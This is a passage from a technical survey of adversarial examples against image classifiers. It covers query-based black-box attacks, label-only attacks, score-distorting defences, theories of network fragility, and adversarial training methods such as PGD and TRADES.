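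### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns class probabilities, the attacker can calculate the loss from them and measure how it changes. The simplest way is finite differences, which changes one value at a time:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ( L(x + μeᵢ, y) − L(x, y) ) / μ

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and μ is a small step. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes images with 268,203 values. A single gradient therefore costs 268,204 queries, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) calculate in *Prior Convictions*, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, who introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in 2017, found ways to reduce the number.

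The attacker can reduce the number of queries much further by estimating the gradient only roughly. Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and chose the rest at random, so about 60% were right overall. With these signs, one step of the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.05 still fooled the network on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* applied to this problem, gets a rough gradient by testing random directions. In its basic form, the estimate from k directions u₁, …, u_k is

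ĝ = (1/k) Σⱼ [ ( L(x + μuⱼ, y) − L(x, y) ) / μ ] · uⱼ

The fraction is the slope of the loss along uⱼ. The average weights each direction by its slope, so directions in which the loss rises steeply count more and directions in which it falls are reversed. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, NES fooled Inception v3 on 77.8% of images under an ℓ∞ budget, and its successful attacks took 1,735 queries on average. Under an ℓ2 budget, it fooled the model on 65.6% of images, with an average of 2,938 queries per successful attack.

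### Gradient estimation as a bandit problem

Ilyas and colleagues proved that when an attacker makes far fewer queries than the image has pixel values, NES gives nearly the same estimate as least squares, which is optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. To do better, the attacker has to use prior knowledge, and Ilyas and colleagues identified two useful facts.

The gradient's direction barely changed from one step of an NES attack to the next. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. NES estimates each gradient without using the previous estimate.

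Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients. Averaging the gradient over square tiles keeps its direction fairly close to the original, so the attacker can estimate one number per tile and colour channel. Tiles six pixels wide reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of 36.

To use both facts, Ilyas and colleagues treated the search for the gradient as a bandit problem in which the learner chooses a vector instead of one of a few arms. In round t, the learner guesses a direction g and incurs the loss

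ℓₜ(g) = −⟨ ∇L(xₜ, y), g / ‖g‖ ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, so the loss is lowest when g points the same way as the gradient. The learner has no access to the whole function ℓₜ, but it can use finite differences to measure the function's value for a particular guess. The function changes between rounds because the image changes.

The learner carries a vector v, its current estimate of the gradient, from one round to the next. Each round has four steps, written here so that v moves towards higher classification loss.

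1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Query the network at two points, x + μ(v + βu) and x + μ(v − βu), where β sets how far the learner explores around v.
3. Compute Δ = [ L(x + μ(v + βu), y) − L(x + μ(v − βu), y) ] / (βμ) · u, and replace v with v + ηΔ, where η is a step size.
4. Move the image by one PGD step, using v in place of the true gradient.

If the loss is higher on the +u side, v turns towards u, and otherwise it turns away. For small steps, Δ is approximately 2⟨∇L, u⟩u, which is a very noisy measurement of the gradient. Two queries alone are far too few to estimate a gradient, but v accumulates measurements from many rounds, which remain useful because successive gradients are similar. To use the similarity of neighbouring pixels, the learner stores one number per tile in v and enlarges v to the full image size before each query.

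The additive rule in the third step is for ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, a multiplicative rule keeps each component of v between −1 and 1:

p = (v + 1)/2

p′ = p · exp(ηΔ) / [ p · exp(ηΔ) + (1 − p) · exp(−ηΔ) ]

v′ = 2p′ − 1

A component that starts at 0 and receives ηΔ = 0.5 twice rises to 0.46 and then to 0.76. Repeated updates in the same direction move it closer to 1 but never past it.

The table compares the attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. The query figures are averages over the images on which NES succeeded, so that harder images do not distort the comparison.

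| Attack | Failures, ℓ∞ | Queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ2 | Queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, using similarity over time | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandit, also using tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Ilyas and colleagues summarise the gain as two to four times fewer queries. In the table, it is about 2.5 times for ℓ∞ and 2.9 times for ℓ2. Over all its successes, including images that NES could not solve, the full bandit attack averaged 1,117 queries for ℓ∞ and 1,858 for ℓ2.

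In this attack, the attacker is the bandit learner, and the network is the environment that supplies the losses. The network is fixed, and its losses are not chosen to oppose the learner. The attacker only needs the label to change, so Ilyas and colleagues report how many queries the attack uses and how often it fails, instead of regret.

### Square Attack's random search

Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The label changes once the margin falls below zero. In the ℓ∞ version, each step picks a randomly placed square in the image and sets the perturbation throughout it to either +ε or −ε in each colour channel. The attack keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares become smaller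 as the search goes on.

This simple search now usually beats gradient estimation. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, ran both kinds of attack on an undefended ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 99.47% of images, averaging 134 queries per success, compared with 87.05% and 252 queries for the bandit attack. Because Square Attack needs no gradient, it can also expose defences that only obfuscate gradients, which is why AutoAttack includes it.

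### Attacks that see only the label

When the target returns only a label, most small changes to an image leave the label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. Label-based attacks therefore start from an image that the network already misclassifies, however different it looks, and bring it closer to the original. Lowd and Meek's spammer similarly started from a message that passed the filter.

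Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this with a random walk. It takes a random step that keeps the image at roughly the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original. If the new image is still misclassified, the attack continues from there. Otherwise, it returns to the previous image and tries another step. Over many steps, the image moves along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original.

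HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, makes better use of each label. It first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the wrongly labelled image and the original. Ten halvings, at one query each, locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. From that point x_b, it tests random directions and computes

ĝ = (1/k) Σⱼ φ(x_b + μuⱼ) · uⱼ

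where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. At the boundary, even a small step can change the label, so these signs show which way the wrongly labelled region lies. The attack moves in that direction, then halves the line to the original again to find a closer boundary point. Javeri and colleagues note that label-based attacks still often need more queries than score-based ones.

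### Defences that disturb the scores

The owner of a network can try to stop score-based attacks by changing the scores the network returns. Adding random noise to the input is simple, but the noise sometimes changes the label, and an attacker can average it out over repeated queries. Other defences change the scores after the network has chosen its label, so clean accuracy stays the same.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes the reported margins so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. Its linear version divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each. With τ = 6, it reports a true margin of 11 as 7, and a true margin of 7 as 11. Square Attack then keeps changes that raise the true margin because they lower the reported one. An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for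 higher reported margins instead. A second version maps true margins to reported ones with a wave that rises in some places and falls in others, rather than with straight lines.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated both versions with a Square Attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. They then proposed a defence that would mislead the attacker in either direction. For a true margin m, let b be the start of its interval and r = m − b. The defence reports one of two values:

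upper: b + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower: b + hτ − hr

It switches between them in narrow stripes, each 2% of the interval's length. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, it reports a true margin of 8.1 as 7.17 and a true margin of 8.0 as 9.2, so an attacker at 8.1 who finds a better image at 8.0 will reject it. All other improvements within the same interval also look worse, so the attacker must jump to the next interval or accept an apparent setback.

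Fu and colleagues tested the defence with four forms of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing 2,500 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Two were the standard and reversing forms. The third accepted apparent setbacks with a fixed probability, and the fourth, simulated annealing, accepted them less often as the attack went on. The table gives the percentage of images that one of their three networks still labelled correctly.

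| Form of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, wave | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Reversing | 5.9 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Fixed chance of accepting setbacks | 36.4 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

Simulated annealing is a weak attack, since it left accuracy at 58.1% even without a defence. The 60.9% that Fu and colleagues take as the defence's worst case is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would withstand a competent attack designed for it. Fu and colleagues also proved that the standard attack is unlikely to succeed against a randomised version of the defence, however many queries it makes. The proof assumes that the original margin is at least τ and that no single step changes the margin much. In practice, the standard attack fooled the network on 27.7% of images,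 so these assumptions must often fail.

The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues uses the network's own gradients to choose returned probabilities that would lead an attacker to infer a direction as far as possible from the true one, while limiting the total change and keeping the same top label. The calculation adds about 15% to the time per query. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 97.90% to 33.83%. It also distorted the probabilities more than the four other defences measured, which matters to honest users who rely on those probabilities.

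Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten answers to each query and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other reversed direction when progress stalled and succeeded on 30.12%. Both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, so neither was well suited to this defence. Averaging cannot help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same query. In a separate check on ten CIFAR-10 images, the misleading direction was on average only 25° to 28° from the true one. A small step 28° off course still achieves 88% of the improvement of a perfectly aimed one, so an attacker with more than 1,000 queries might do considerably better.

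Neither of the 2026 defences changes the label that the network returns, so neither affects attacks that use only labels, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge of their own defence. These attacks include Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the substitute attack of 2016.

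## Why small perturbations change a network's output

The linear explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues accounts for how thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one, but not for why training leaves a network sensitive to changes that people cannot see. Later researchers have looked for the cause in the training data, the number of examples or parameters, or the way a network stores what it has learned.

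### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn this sensitivity because it helps them classify. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

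useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robust: E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

E stands for the average over the data. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, robust or not. If photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, a network will use them, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation.

The main experiment on CIFAR-10 had four steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on the normal training images.
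2. Use PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to alter every training image so that this network gives it the next class in the list. A dog, for example, becomes a frog.
3. Label each altered image with that next class. To a person, the whole training set now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from what people see in the pictures, it would have called dogs frogs and scored close to zero. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to recognise real frogs. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images. As a control, they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies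 less on fragile patterns. The new network then labelled 5.8% of the test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class in the list.

They also tried the reverse, pairing each original training image with an unrelated one and adjusting the unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to both in the same way. This was meant to keep only robust features. Ordinary training on the adjusted images gave a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 21.85% at the same perturbation budget, compared with a robust accuracy of 0% when training on the originals.

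The online journal *Distill* published several responses. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. A linear model that used only ten demonstrably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images, so leakage explains part of that result. After training on the next-class images, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result from the next-class images is therefore the better evidence, and Goh accepted that fragile features plausibly account for most of it.

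Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, let it label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A second network trained on these images with the first network's wrong labels still classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Wallace suggests that the labels contain information about the first network, which the second partly recovers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this restates their own hypothesis, since recovering what a network has learned helps on real images only if what it learned is useful.

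Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found adversarial perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful. The method searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others kept giving the correct label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled their target on 98.6% of images but transferred to a freshly trained network on only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on the resulting mislabelled images classified 2.5% of the test set correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never meant to exclude such cases, and that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of a network's vulnerability comes from useful features and how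 much from such quirks.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

If fragile features are useful, a network that gives them up should lose accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which this loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. There is one strong feature and, in this example, 10,000 weak ones:

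x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₁₀₀₀₁ ~ N(0.03y, 1)

N(μ, v) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the distribution N(0.03y, 1/10,000), whose standard deviation is 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.87% of the time, and a classifier that uses it is 99.87% accurate.

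An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the expected value of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. Accuracy falls to 0.13%, although each shift is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1. The strong feature, x₁, is ±1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

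No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this distribution. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on unaltered data. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those examples. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong in 95% of examples. The classifier follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of these, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error rate is e, robust accuracy is at most e · p/(1 − p). More data would not help, because this limit comes from the distribution itself.

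Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that such an attack may change the true class. If x₁ is already −1 and the attacker reverses the weak features to match, the altered example looks like class −1, and a classifier that labels it −1 has not made a mistake. With 10,000 weak features, the objection applies to nearly every attacked example, because the reversed features far outweigh x₁. The toy problem represents images poorly in this respect, since a perturbed photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

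Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether image classes overlap as the argument requires. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. If all images from different classes are at least 2r apart (here r would be 0.106), a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member stays correct under every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier would need every possible image of each class, so the proof shows that accuracy and robustness can coexist, but not how to learn both from 50,000 images. Yang and colleagues blame the accuracy loss on current training methods, whose results carry over poorly from training images to new ones.

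### Too few examples or too few parameters

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. Their model has two classes of images with d pixels, and the class averages are θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. Each pixel also gets normal noise with standard deviation σ, a small constant times d^(1/4).

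One labelled example x is enough for 99% clean accuracy, because a linear classifier with weights w = y · x gives a new image a score with a signal of about d, which is larger than the noise. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower that score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight is mostly noise of size σ, so the reduction is about ε · d · σ, which is larger than the signal once ε exceeds roughly 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the classifier becomes robust when n reaches about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

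Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method, linear or otherwise, can do much better. If θ is random and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is almost 50%, about the same as guessing. For a fixed ε, robust learning thus needs more examples than ordinary learning by a factor that grows roughly as √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each.

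The gap depends on the data. In a second model, every pixel is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 removes small perturbations and needs no extra data. This may explain why defences do so well on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, though the proofs do not cover photographs.

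Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, look at the number of parameters instead. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise that the inputs cannot predict.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function stays close to its average value on nearly all of them. Formally, P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2cL²) for a constant c.
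- The family of functions has p parameters of limited size, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.

Suppose a function in the family fits n training labels better than the noise should allow, by a margin g in mean squared error. With high probability,

L ≥ C · g · √(nd/p)

where C collects constants and a logarithmic term. The reason is that a smooth function is almost constant over the data. The chance that any particular one matches the noise in n labels is about exp(−g²nd/L²), leaving out constants. A family with p parameters contains very roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them can be expected to fit only if p is at least about g²nd/L².

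A network can memorise n labels with about n parameters, but L must then be of order √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters, or 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This count is crude, since photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so a network of that size may still be fragile. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes the assumptions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) recovers the same rate and extends the law to functions with several outputs and to data that are not independent.

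An experiment by Nakkiran illustrates how memorising noise can make a network vulnerable to small perturbations. The task was to tell black images (−1) from white ones (+1), with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A network was trained on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. It then changed its answer on almost every test image when each pixel moved by 0.01, whereas a linear classifier for the same task can withstand changes of 0.9. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels.

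### Features that share directions inside a network

More recent work looks for the cause in the network's internal activations. A layer with m units has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more features than that if it lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, then reading feature j from the layer gives

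aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The reading of a target feature includes interference, which is the sum of the contributions from other features that overlap with it. Interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5. Overlap is common. ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, so some class directions must overlap.

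Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. They had no way to control superposition in a full-sized network, so for ResNet-18 they measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

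Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used small linear networks in which they could recompute the true class after every perturbation. They derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between classes, and PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the derived direction is the gradient of the gap between two class scores. The control provides stronger evidence, because none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes.

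Results from the same networks suggest that attacks transfer because different networks arrange their directions similarly. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into image classifiers, before the final scores. They compared the overlaps between classes with the effect that successful attacks had on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, so superposition in this layer cannot fully explain why attacks work. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for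 vulnerability.

### Which accounts fit together, and what they imply for a remedy

A network that has to ignore fragile features gets less information from each image and so needs more images, which is why Ilyas and colleagues regard the sample-complexity gap as a natural consequence of their account. Gorton and Lewis similarly reason that if perturbations are interfering combinations of useful features, a network could learn from mislabelled images that contain them. Stevinson and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about where fragility comes from. They think the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps. The sharpest disagreement is over whether robustness reduces accuracy. The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues implies a permanent loss, but the distances that Yang and colleagues measured give no reason to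 expect one on standard image collections.

The explanations also suggest different remedies. If networks are vulnerable because they rely on useful but fragile features, reducing overfitting will not be enough, and training has to discourage the network from using those features, as adversarial training does. Schmidt and colleagues' result suggests collecting more data, which would not help in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Bubeck and Sellke's bound suggests using larger networks, or stopping training before the network memorises noise.

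Superposition suggests giving features more room, although a network of a given size would then represent fewer of them. It also casts doubt on weight decay, a common treatment for overfitting that penalises large weights. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay on a CIFAR-10 network, the effective number of dimensions it used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlaps and the effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. That correlation describes which attacks succeed rather than how many, so the loss of robust accuracy could be large or small.

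## Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training attacks a network as it learns and trains it on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. Most later work builds on Mądry and colleagues, who used PGD instead and expressed the training goal as a single optimisation problem.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

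minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

If the inner maximum, the highest cross-entropy loss on an image under any permitted perturbation, is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class always has a probability above one half, so no permitted attack can change the predicted label. But in practice, training can only use the highest loss that an attack finds, which may be lower than the true maximum.

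On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation of up to 8/255 to each.
2. Run seven steps of PGD, with a step size of 2/255, against the network's current weights.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images.
4. Move the weights a small distance against this gradient, discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

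By the time training returns to an image, the network has changed, and the attack starts from scratch. Each batch requires seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

### Why the attack has to find the maximum

The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and moves when they change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this under certain conditions. Write the worst-case loss on one image as φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y). If the gradient of L with respect to θ is continuous in both θ and δ, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

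∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ; x + δ*, y)

At the maximum, no small permitted change to δ raises the loss to first order, so changes in δ* contribute nothing to the gradient.

If the attack misses the perturbation with the highest loss, training can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the network has one weight θ and the attacker has two possible perturbations, with losses of 2θ and 3 − θ. At θ = 2, the losses are 4 and 1. A good attack finds the first perturbation, whose loss has a gradient of 2, so training lowers θ. At θ = 1.9, the worst-case loss has fallen to 3.8. A weak attack finds the second perturbation, whose loss has a gradient of −1, so training raises θ. At θ = 2.1, the worst-case loss has risen to 4.2, but training appears to be working because the loss under the weak attack has fallen to 0.9.

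Mądry and colleagues go further in their appendix and conclude that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. That is wrong when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. In the toy problem, both losses are 2 at θ = 1, and moving θ in either direction raises one of them, and so raises the worst-case loss.

Real networks also break the theorem's conditions. Common components such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, leave the loss with kinks where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local maxima, but they argue that each is the true maximum within some smaller set of perturbations, so the training step makes progress against that set. This guarantee is much weaker, and they rely mainly on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

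### What the first robust networks gave up

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. The table gives their accuracy on unaltered test images and on test images attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
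| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered the narrow network's clean accuracy by 13 points and the wide one's by 8. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the need for a more complicated decision boundary. A simple boundary may separate the images themselves, but not the whole region of permitted perturbations around each image. On MNIST, their smallest networks trained successfully on ordinary images, but gave every image the same label when trained adversarially.

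In a larger, adversarially trained MNIST network, only three of the 32 filters in the first layer were active. Each set pixel values below some threshold to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. When Mądry and colleagues built such filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

### TRADES

The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds:

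robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but a permitted perturbation could push across the decision boundary. If a network mislabels 100 of 1,000 images and an attack could flip another 400, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 40%, and the robust error, their sum, is 50%.

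Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

minimise over θ: E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output, and the paper writes β as 1/λ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the outputs for the unaltered and altered images, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A common choice for the second term, used for example in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

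KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the attack and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the divergence is 0.23. If an attack leaves the probabilities unchanged, the divergence is zero, even when the network is wrong. The second term would therefore be zero for a network that gave every image the same output, and only the first term prevents training from producing such a network.

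The attack in TRADES must start from a slightly, randomly changed copy of the image. The second term of the loss measures the difference between the model's outputs for the original and changed images. At the original image the outputs are identical, so this term is at its minimum and has no gradient to follow.

Raising β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and 20 steps of PGD.

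| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Most of the gain in robustness came with the first few points of lost clean accuracy, and the last few added little. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, the same range of β raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

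With a larger network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.0% under PGD for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Much of this gain of nearly ten points came from something other than a better loss, although the loss had seemed to explain it.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, when training continues after they fit the training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained classifiers can get worse on attacked test images as training continues. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then fell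 to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" reports that continued adversarial training can lower a network's robust accuracy on test data, an effect it calls robust overfitting. The effect appeared on four datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, continuing to train a publicly released network lowered its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

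The published TRADES result came from a network saved near its peak. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES training to the end, robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its peak, scored 57.7% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues used, slightly more than the published TRADES result. Choosing the stopping point on test images inflates the measured accuracy, but the effect here was small. A ResNet-18 scored 53.1% when the stopping point was chosen on 1,000 images held back from training, compared with 53.3% at the best point on the test set.

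Rice and colleagues also tried the standard remedies for overfitting on ResNet-18. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 44.8% with weight decay, 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of training images), and 51.2% with cutout (which blanks out part of each image). None of these alone worked as well as stopping early. Wider networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy, but it still declined afterwards.

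Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled, and peak robust accuracy rose to 59.8%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs more examples, though Rice and colleagues consider robust overfitting only partly explained.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

The attack steps take up most of the computation, so researchers have tried using a single step. Mądry and colleagues had already seen this fail. After they trained a wide network on fast gradient sign examples, its accuracy was 95.1% on test images altered by that attack, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0% under PGD.

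In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made one-step training work by starting from a random perturbation within the budget, taking one step of 10/255, and cutting any change larger than 8/255 back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 46.1% robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts. It scored 0% when trained without the random start or with a step of 16/255.

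Single-step training took about 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, while the original code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of that difference came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same two improvements, seven-step training reached 45% in 17 minutes and 50.7% in a longer run of 69 minutes. The single step itself therefore made training about three times faster, but lost a few points of robustness.

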